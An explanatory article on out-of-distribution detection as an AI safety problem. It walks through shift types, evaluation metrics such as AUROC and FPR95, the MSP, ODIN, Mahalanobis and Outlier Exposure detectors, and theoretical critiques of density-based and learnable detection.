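# Out-of-distribution detection as AI safety research

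## The detection task and its first statement as a safety problem

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input is unlike the data the model learned from, so that a person or a simpler fallback rule can take over before the model makes a mistake. Statisticians have looked for outliers for many decades, but work on the problem for deep neural networks began to grow quickly only in 2016. That year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included a broader version of the problem in a short list of practical safety problems. In 2021, the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* included the wider field of anomaly detection.

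Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of cats and trucks, and someone then gives it a picture of a dog on a road. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the logits are 1 for cat and 5 for truck, softmax gives truck a probability of about 98%. Because cat and truck are the only classes, softmax can't assign any probability to "neither". The 98% reflects only how far the truck logit exceeds the cat logit, so it is a mistake to read it as a 98% chance that the picture contains a truck.

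In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it had for actual trucks.

### Two kinds of shift

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). For the classifier above, these are photographs of cats and trucks like those it trained on. Inputs from a different distribution are OOD, though researchers disagree about which distributions should count. The dog is an example of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on. A cartoon of a cat is an example of covariate shift, where the input looks different from the training images but "cat" is still the correct label.

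*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives similar formal definitions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes between training and deployment, while P(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, stays fixed. Under semantic shift, none of the labels in the new data appear in the training data, so every label the model can choose is wrong.

The distinction matters because users usually want opposite responses to the two kinds of shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that mainstream detection research focuses on semantic shift, while the usual hope for covariate shift is that the model will still perform well. But they allow exceptions. A hospital might prefer a diagnostic model that declines any scan that deviates from its training data, even if the scan shows a familiar disease. Hodge, Paterson and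 Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give more everyday causes of covariate shift, such as using a vision model at night after training it on daytime images, a camera that has begun to blur, or more fog than the designers planned for.

Both shifts can also occur together. A change in weather, for example, affects both familiar and unfamiliar objects, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that existing detectors perform worse in this setting.

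### The 2016 statement of the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. In some accidents, the designer has picked the wrong objective, or has the right one but lacks the resources to check it often. The paper's seventh section, on robustness to distributional change, covers a different failure, in which the objective is fine but the system makes bad decisions because its training data did not prepare it for the situations it encounters.

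The paper's running example is a fictional cleaning robot. If the robot learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, it could do a lot of harm by using them in an office. The office might also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and tries to wash with soap. The paper gives a real example from its authors' work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean speech did very poorly on noisy speech and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

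Poor performance becomes a safety problem when the model is confident in its wrong answers. A doctor may still review a wrong diagnosis if a medical classifier gives it a low score, but nobody checks it if the score is high. Amodei and his co-authors extended this concern to safety checks. An engineer might add a rule that a robot may proceed only if its vision system judges the route clear. But the vision system is also a trained model, so it can wrongly judge an unfamiliar route to be clear, and the check then passes without warning. I think this is the most important step in the argument, because it rules out the obvious remedy of adding another learned component and trusting it. The same problem applies to OOD detectors, most of which rely on a trained network.

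The paper formalises the problem by supposing that a model is trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on a possibly different one, p*. Developers have plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. The paper sets two requirements: the model often performs well on p*, and "it knows when it is performing badly", ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. A model that is wrong about everything in the new setting fails the first requirement but can still meet the second by reporting that it is wrong.

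The second demand is hard to meet because nobody can measure the error rate on p* directly without labels from it. One workaround is to assume pure covariate shift, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Developers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), which makes examples typical of deployment count for more, and estimate performance on p*. If night scenes make up 1% of training and 50% of deployment, each night scene gets a weight of 50. The estimate then depends on a small number of images, and its variance can become infinite as the two distributions move apart. Amodei and colleagues also objected that the assumption is untestable, because it concerns labels that nobody has. If it is false, the system fails silently, which was the original problem.

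"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes methods that model only the errors as more promising. Given a trained model and unlabelled data from p*, these methods aim to estimate how often the model is wrong. This could work even when p* looks nothing like p₀, because the method would only have to report a high error rate.

Once a system has detected the problem, the natural response is to ask a person, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. The system could instead fall back on a cautious policy, though the paper's authors knew of no work that had combined research on such policies with detection. A system that acts in the world could also gather more information, for instance by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. The authors called this whole area "mostly unexplored". Safety engineers now treat the response as something to specify before deployment.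 Hodge and colleagues, for example, describe an update strategy that sets out the immediate action after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the underlying fault.

### From a distribution to a single input

In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), Liu, Tang and colleagues complained that researchers still often connected the two subjects only by informal analogy. One part of the connection had become measurable much earlier, in October 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel released *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The paper replaced the broad question about p* with two narrower ones that a detector must answer for each input separately: whether the classifier will get it wrong, and whether it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

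*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed a simple detector for both kinds of example, based on the softmax probability of the predicted class. As motivation, it stated that estimating when a model is in error "is of great concern to AI Safety", and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That statement is about misclassification, but most of the later literature took up out-of-distribution detection.

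This would hardly matter if the two tasks came to the same thing, but they don't. A model can be right about an OOD input and wrong about an ID one, as the cat-and-truck classifier illustrates:

| Input | Model's output | Ideal error predictor | Ideal OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | cat | accepts | accepts |
| Awkward photograph of a cat, typical of the training data | truck | flags | accepts |
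| Cartoon of a cat | cat | accepts | flags, if covariate shift counts |
| Photograph of a dog | truck | flags | flags |

Hendrycks and Gimpel found an example of the third row when they added background noise to speech recordings and tested a network that identifies speech sounds. The distorted audio was plainly OOD, yet the error rate rose only from 29.69% on the ordinary test set to 30.43%. They argued that detecting such inputs may still be worthwhile in practice. That is reasonable, but it needs a justification other than preventing the model's errors.

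Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured the gap more directly by asking how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. No such detector exists, but the researchers could simulate one because they knew which images in their experiments were OOD. They tested it on 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. In the 18 experiments with new classes, which should favour the detector, it typically missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on covariate shift and on images an attacker had altered to fool the model.

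In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 1,000 ID images wrong and necessarily gets all 1,000 images of new classes wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of these 1,080 errors, or 93%, and misses the 80 on ID images. If new classes are rare, as they might be in ordinary use, and only 10 such images turn up, the same detector catches 10 of 90 errors, or 11%. The protection from OOD detection therefore depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are, and a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images will overstate it when OOD inputs are rare in use.

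A detector can also do harm by rejecting inputs that the classifier gets right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images by a factor of two, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected the whole brightened set would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. They also compared six existing monitors and found that the results depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting OOD inputs or on detecting errors.

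According to *ImageNet-OOD*, some recent researchers define an image as in-distribution (ID) if the model classifies it correctly and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Under this definition, detecting OOD images is the same task as detecting misclassified ones.

### Scores, thresholds and two versions of FPR95

Almost every detector computes a single number for each input, called a detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Suppose higher scores mean "more like the training data", so the system flags anything below the threshold. Four ID inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs score 0.97, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. No threshold separates the two groups. At 0.80, the system wrongly flags one ID input and misses one OOD input. Lowering the threshold to 0.58 removes the false alarm, but the system then misses two OOD inputs.

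Since the right threshold depends on the application, researchers usually report a figure that doesn't require one. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The eight scores above make 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than all four OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than three each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. So 12 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, which is an AUROC of 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, where 70% to 80% is fair and anything above 90% is excellent.

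AUROC stays the same whichever group counts as "positive", as long as the sign of the scores is reversed along with the labels. But the other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so its meaning depends on which group counts as positive.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treated ID inputs as positive. It set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treated OOD inputs as positive instead, so its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs and its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD.

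The two versions give different results on the eight scores. With only four inputs in each group, reaching 95% requires all four. To accept every ID input, the threshold must be just below 0.60, which also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, so the first version gives 50%. To catch every OOD input, the threshold must be just above 0.97, which also flags three of the four ID inputs, so the second version gives 75%.

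In the literature, the more common danger is that different quantities look alike. For the same softmax baseline, with the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 34.7% on one OOD dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported an average of 34.9% over several. The first figure is a rate of missed OOD inputs and the second is a rate of false alarms, so they cannot be compared directly. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without noting the change. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts ID inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

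Both versions are valid, but the second seems closer to the real safety question because it fixes how many OOD inputs the system must catch and then measures how many ID inputs it wrongly flags. However, setting its threshold requires a sample of the OOD inputs to come, which an operator usually doesn't have, while the first version needs only held-out ID data.

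## How four standard detectors work

Four detectors published between 2016 and 2018 became standard reference points for OOD detection. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN compute a detection score from a classifier's output. The Mahalanobis method computes one from the classifier's features, usually the vector the network produces just before the logits. Outlier Exposure changes the classifier's training so that a simple score works better.

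### Maximum softmax probability

MSP is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It takes the logits z and returns the softmax probability of the predicted class:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier computes these probabilities anyway, so MSP needs no extra training and has no settings apart from the threshold.

In a classifier with three classes, logits of (4, 1, 0) give an MSP score of about 0.94, while (2, 1.5, 1) gives about 0.51 because no class stands out. With a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the first input and flags the second. If an OOD input produces logits of (8, 1, 0), its score is about 0.999, so the system accepts it too. MSP's main weakness is that a single large logit is enough for an OOD input to pass. The exponential in the softmax makes this worse, since raising the top logit from 4 to 8 multiplies its term by about 55.

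Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that networks often assign high confidence to OOD inputs. A network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset had a mean confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise. MSP still distinguished the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the real digits usually scored even higher. The probability is therefore misleading as a measure of confidence, but comparing it with the scores of ordinary inputs can still help detect OOD inputs.

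MSP worked less well when the OOD data resembled the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to label the part of speech of each word in newswire text, then tested it on tweets and weblogs. Scoring each word separately, MSP reached 80% on the tweets but only 61% on the weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire. The weblog result may matter less because weblogs contain the same parts of speech as newswire, so the network may have labelled the words correctly. MSP's AUROC of 75% in a test with new classes is more worrying. For that test, the researchers trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup topics and held out another five as OOD data.

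Larger classifiers still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 14 models, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of the images from three OOD datasets.

### ODIN

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced, also uses the largest softmax probability, but it changes both the softmax and the input. It leaves the trained classifier as it is. The change to the softmax is to divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

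Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues mostly used T = 1000, which makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the score depends on the tiny differences that remain.

To see what those differences measure, let dᵢ be the amount by which the largest logit exceeds logit i. The largest probability is then 1 / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ/T). When T is large, exp(−dᵢ/T) is close to 1 − dᵢ/T, so with N classes:

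S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − Σᵢ dᵢ/T)

The sum of the dᵢ is N times the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. At T = 1000, inputs with a larger gap therefore get a higher score.

A high temperature can correct a mistake that MSP makes. Suppose a classifier's classes are dog, cat and truck. A photograph of a dog might give logits of (6, 5, 0), because dogs look more like cats than like trucks, while an OOD image gives (3, 1, 1). MSP wrongly gives the OOD image a higher score than the dog, 0.79 compared with 0.73. At T = 1000 the dog scores higher, 0.3341 compared with 0.3338, because the gap between its largest logit and its average logit is 2.33, while the OOD image's gap is 1.33. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks, where the remaining logits tended to be more spread out for ID images than for OOD ones. But a high temperature doesn't help with the OOD input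 whose logits are (8, 1, 0), which still scores higher than the input with logits (4, 1, 0) because its gap is 5 and the other's is only 2.33.

ODIN's other change is to alter the input slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the effect of each pixel on the score. The formula shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score. The network then scores the altered image x̃. Attackers use a similar calculation to lower the probability of the correct class. For small ε, the log of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

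With both changes, the share of OOD images that the system wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a type of image network. The ID data was CIFAR-10, and the OOD data was cropped images from TinyImageNet. On the same test, the share fell less for another network, a Wide ResNet, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

ODIN helped much less when the OOD classes resembled the ID ones. The researchers trained the DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and used the other 20 as OOD test data. The DenseNet wrongly accepted 84.1% of the OOD images with MSP and 81.1% with ODIN.

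Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset. They held out 1,000 images, kept the settings that worked best on them, and tested ODIN on the remaining images. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that this tailors the detector to each source of anomalies, which operators rarely know in advance, and said their own results were therefore not directly comparable with ODIN's.

Liang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They tuned ODIN on one OOD dataset and tested it on others, and most of the improvement remained. The DenseNet's error on cropped TinyImageNet images stayed at 4.3% even when they tuned the settings on Gaussian noise. On cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset, the error rose from about 8% to 13.8% with settings from other datasets, but this was still well below MSP's 39.3%. This is fairly good evidence that the exact choice of OOD data mattered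 little in these tests, but it doesn't show that ODIN can do without OOD data altogether.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moved the score from the logits to the features. Their method first runs the training data through the finished classifier and records the feature vector h(x) of each example. It then computes the mean μₖ of the features for each class k, and a single covariance matrix C that describes how features vary around their class means. All the classes share this matrix. The score of a new input depends on its distance from the nearest class mean:

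M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the training data normally vary in each direction. For example, suppose there are two features, the class mean is (0, 0), and C is diagonal with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because a deviation of 2 is common in the first feature and very unusual in the second. Their detection scores are therefore −1 and −16, so the system flags (0, 2) first.

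Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Like ODIN, the full method alters the input slightly to raise its score. It also computes a distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum of these distances. To choose the weights, the researchers trained a small model to separate ID examples from negative ones. The full method therefore needs negative examples, which in the main experiments came from the OOD dataset used in the test.

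Lee and colleagues therefore also tried tuning without OOD data. They altered ID images slightly to make the classifier fail and used the altered images as the negative examples. The table gives their results for a ResNet, another image network, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the OOD data. Each figure is the share of OOD images that the detector caught while accepting 95% of ID images.

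| Detector | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on altered ID images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% (nothing to tune) | 32.5% (nothing to tune) |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 40.3% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only, input unaltered | 54.5% (nothing to tune) | 54.5% (nothing to tune) |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, input altered | 96.4% | 75.8% |

The plain Mahalanobis score beat MSP without any tuning, so the features contained useful information that MSP missed. But ODIN lost more than half of its detections when it was no longer tuned on SVHN images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it then caught only 12.2% of the SVHN images, while MSP caught 20.3%.

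Lee and colleagues concluded that their own method keeps its performance when tuned without OOD data. That was true in some of their tests. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, for example, the share of LSUN scenes caught fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%, but when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, it fell from 90.9% to 56.6%. Although the full Mahalanobis method still beat ODIN in both cases, the tuning objection applied to some of its best results too.

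It is also unclear why the method works. If the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities take the form of a softmax. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. This doesn't follow, because a classifier can have a softmax output without Gaussian features.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, called the shared covariance implausible and looked for another explanation of why the detector works. They split the 512 final features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into directions, ordered by how much the training data varied along each. The top 9 directions were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But those 503 were better for detecting SVHN images,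 with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% for the top 9 and 93.92% for all 512. A version that ignored the classes and measured distance from one overall mean also reached 93.92%.

The method seems to detect OOD inputs mainly by their unusual values in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi inferred that it uses different information than ODIN does, and found that combining the two improved detection. However, an OOD input may not look unusual in those directions, and if its features fall near a class mean, the method accepts it.

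### Outlier Exposure

MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method all work with a finished classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues instead trained the classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They used an auxiliary dataset of outliers, which needs no labels, and minimised a loss with two parts:

Loss = average over ID examples of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′)]

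The part for ID examples is the usual classification loss, where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The part for outliers is lowest when the classifier gives all N classes the same probability, and λ sets its weight. With three classes, the outlier part is log 3, or about 1.1, for equal probabilities and about 5 for logits of (8, 1, 0), which had an MSP score of 0.999. Training therefore pushes the classifier away from confident outputs on outliers, and MSP can then serve as the detector.

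For the CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images. The method requires these outliers to be disjoint from the test outliers, so the researchers removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets. This rule applies only to individual images, so pictures of similar objects could still appear in both sets. The researchers chose λ using noise and distorted ID images rather than the test outliers, which avoids the objection they made to ODIN.

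With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD images, the share of ID images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, averaged over several OOD datasets. The training also helped detect outliers very different from those it used. For a house-number classifier that had seen only natural photographs as outliers, the false alarm rate in a test with emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

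The choice of auxiliary data affects how well the detector works. ID images with added noise were poor outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Variety helped more than size, and 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as a larger number. But even varied outliers didn't help much when the test classes were close to the training classes. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, false alarms fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%.

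Outlier Exposure may also make the classifier less accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Li and colleagues tested images under covariate shift, such as CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur or snow added and pictures of the same classes from other datasets. Outlier Exposure cut accuracy on these images by over 10%, although it improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes. Accuracy probably fell because the training makes the classifier uncertain about a wide range of images, including some that it could otherwise have classified correctly.

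Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet with outliers from the start, using different auxiliary data, and also found a loss of accuracy on ordinary ID images. Training with outliers from the start doesn't explain this loss by itself, because when Hendrycks and colleagues did the same, the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.26%. The size of the loss probably depends on other parts of the setup, such as the network and the auxiliary data. An operator who often uses a camera in fog should measure the loss on foggy images before using the method, because a test on ordinary images could miss it.

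### How the methods rank now

Recent comparisons don't support a fixed order among MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis, although the scores published from 2016 to 2018 suggest steady progress from each to the next. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, on both similar OOD images and more distant ones such as digits and textures. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) covers larger models trained on ImageNet, with NINCO, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes, as the OOD data. *MARVEL* (2026) includes tests on medical images, and the table shows only those on retinal scans.

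| Comparison | Measure | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RankOOD*, similar images | False positive rate (lower is better) | 54.8% | 57.9% | 83.5% |
| *RankOOD*, distant images | False positive rate (lower is better) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 72.3% |
| *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, average over models | False positive rate (lower is better) | 55.8% | not listed | 46.5% |
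| *MARVEL*, retinal scans | AUROC (higher is better) | 90.9% | not listed | 71.5% |

On CIFAR-100, MSP is slightly ahead of ODIN and well ahead of Mahalanobis, the reverse of the 2018 order. The older results relied on settings tuned to each OOD dataset, which probably explains part of the change. Even when it combines several layers, the Mahalanobis method does poorly on the similar images, with a false positive rate of 95.9%, compared with 2.8% on handwritten digits.

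Mahalanobis does better with the ImageNet models, though not all of them. For one model trained on a larger version of ImageNet, MSP had a false positive rate of 40.8% and Mahalanobis 47.5%. In the medical tests, MSP did better by 17 to 19 points on all three datasets. But the classifier there was trained with a method for datasets in which some classes are rare, so the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

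The most recent of these comparisons, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), covers 21 detectors that work with an already trained classifier, so it leaves out Outlier Exposure. Its OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set. For every network, some version of the Mahalanobis score was the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best. But the test was very hard for all the detectors, and the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%.

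## Whether the question is well-posed

Some researchers think high error rates on a hard benchmark reflect a problem with the task itself, though they may only mean that detectors need more work. These researchers raise four objections that need different replies: the definition of OOD is incomplete, low density is the wrong test, a detector can't learn enough from ID data alone, and classifier scores measure something other than whether an input is OOD.

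### Which other distribution?

OOD inputs are defined as coming from "a different distribution" than the training data, but this definition leaves open which one. Almost any change makes a distribution different. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of cat and truck photographs, then used at a veterinary clinic, where it receives mostly photographs of cats. The distribution has changed, although every photograph may look just like a training image, and a single photograph of a cat could have come from either distribution.

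In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticised "difference-in-distribution" as a definition and distinguished four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. For the cat-and-truck classifier, examples might be, respectively, rotated training photographs, photographs from another country, pictures of anything except cats and trucks, and computer-generated patterns. Farquhar and Gal worried that people might mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

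In their survey, Yang and colleagues reply that the application determines which distribution matters. For most tasks it is the distribution of labels, so semantic shift makes an input OOD but covariate shift doesn't. For a game-playing program that can't transfer to other environments, it is the distribution of inputs, and the program should refuse to act in any environment that differs from training. Ahmed and Courville (2020) had similarly argued in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that the OOD data of practical interest differ in meaning "for a specified context".

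This reply works once someone has named the application. But then being OOD depends on the application as well as the input, so good results for one application may not carry over to another. The label rule also leaves some borderline cases. For example, someone has to decide whether a lynx counts as a cat before anyone can measure errors on a benchmark.

### Low density

Modeling only the ID data is one way to avoid choosing an OOD distribution. A generative model can estimate the density at each input, meaning how much probability it places around that input, and a detector can flag inputs where the density is low.

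In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a model that computes densities exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it images of house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389, so the model gave higher density to images unlike any it had trained on. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the density of a typical SVHN image was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

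The densities of the whole SVHN set were shifted upwards, so a few odd images didn't cause this result. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than SVHN images.

Zhang and Wischik (2022) argued in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that even a perfect model can assign higher density to OOD data than to ID data. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ID data and 0.1 for OOD data. Under the true ID density, the average log density is about −1.42 for ID data and −0.92 for OOD data. The OOD values score higher because they all lie near 0, where the ID density is greatest. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for SVHN, whose pixel values have roughly the same mean as those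 of CIFAR-10 but vary less.

Samples can also be rare where density is highest. If 3,072 values each independently follow a standard normal distribution, the density is highest where all of them are 0, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing for typicality instead, which flags inputs whose density is unusually high or low. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on what one measures. For example, the point where every value is 0 is very unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its values.

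#### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, made a more general argument. Describing the same data in different coordinates changes the density. If an invertible function f turns x into f(x), the new density is the old one divided by the amount by which f stretches the space around x:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

A standard normal variable has a density of about 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, so a density test would flag 4 long before 0. The variable's cumulative distribution function replaces each value with the probability of getting a smaller one, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes about 0.99997. This change of variable divides the original density, p(x), by the function's slope, which is also p(x), so the new density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. A density test then has no reason to flag any point over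 another, even though the new values can be converted back and no information has been lost.

Le Lan and Dinh showed that a similar change of coordinates works in any number of dimensions, and that a suitable choice can produce almost any ranking of the points. They think whether a point is an anomaly shouldn't depend on the coordinates, at least with unlimited data and a perfect model.

Le Lan and Dinh accept the objection that nobody chooses image formats to mislead a detector, but point out that camera settings and image resizing also change the coordinates, and that engineers rarely choose them with anomaly detection in mind. Density tests may still work in some cases, but their argument shows that each test relies on an assumption about the coordinates, which somebody should state and defend.

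#### The missing half of the ratio

Bayes' rule shows what else a detector needs:

P(OOD | x) = P(OOD) · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the density of all inputs the system receives, ID and OOD together. P(OOD) is the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on p(x|OOD)/p(x), which increases with the likelihood ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x|ID). A model of the ID data gives p(x|ID) but not p(x|OOD), which the ranking also requires.

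In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the likelihood ratio at x = 0 is 10. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input of 0 has a 9% chance of being OOD, while an input of 1 has almost no chance. So the point with the highest ID density is also the most likely to be OOD. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

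Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio, which other researchers had presented as a fix for density models, is a principled method. For any two known distributions and any fixed rate of false alarms, the ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs. Since the real OOD distribution is unknown, developers have to specify a proxy for it. With a constant proxy, the ratio reduces to the plain density test. A collection of other images is a more informative proxy, and so is a file compressor, which in effect gives higher probability to images that compress well. Images of house numbers are simple, so they score highly under both the CIFAR-10 model and the compressor, and taking the ratio removes much of their advantage.

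This answers the objection for the proxy the developer has chosen. If real OOD inputs differ from the proxy, the ratio may rank them badly. Zhang and Wischik left open how well a proxy generalises. They also defend low density as a test for outliers, meaning unusual points within one distribution. Le Lan and Dinh's argument counts against that use too, because which points have the lowest density depends on the coordinates.

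### What ID data can teach

More ID data can't always make up for the lack of a proxy. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved several theorems about when it can't. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on ID data, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the amount of data grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a chosen family.

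If the family contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable except in trivial cases, because the ID and OOD distributions can overlap. Suppose some blurred photographs could be either ID or OOD. A detector makes fewer errors by accepting them if OOD inputs are rare, and by rejecting them if OOD inputs are common. But the ID data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which choice is better.

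AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for it. One OOD distribution might overlap with the ID data on blurred photographs and another on dark ones. The best ranking puts blurred photographs below dark ones in the first case and above them in the second, and again the ID data can't show which case applies.

Removing the overlap isn't enough. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

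- The available detectors have limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension.
- For every input, at least one of these detectors would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition, which is normally enough for learning in ordinary classification. Fang and colleagues also found cases where OOD detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the model has enough capacity. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even for a small colour image it is 256^3,072, so this guarantee means little in practice. They concluded that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

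#### A weaker standard

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still produce a good detector, but the amount of data it needs can depend on the distribution.

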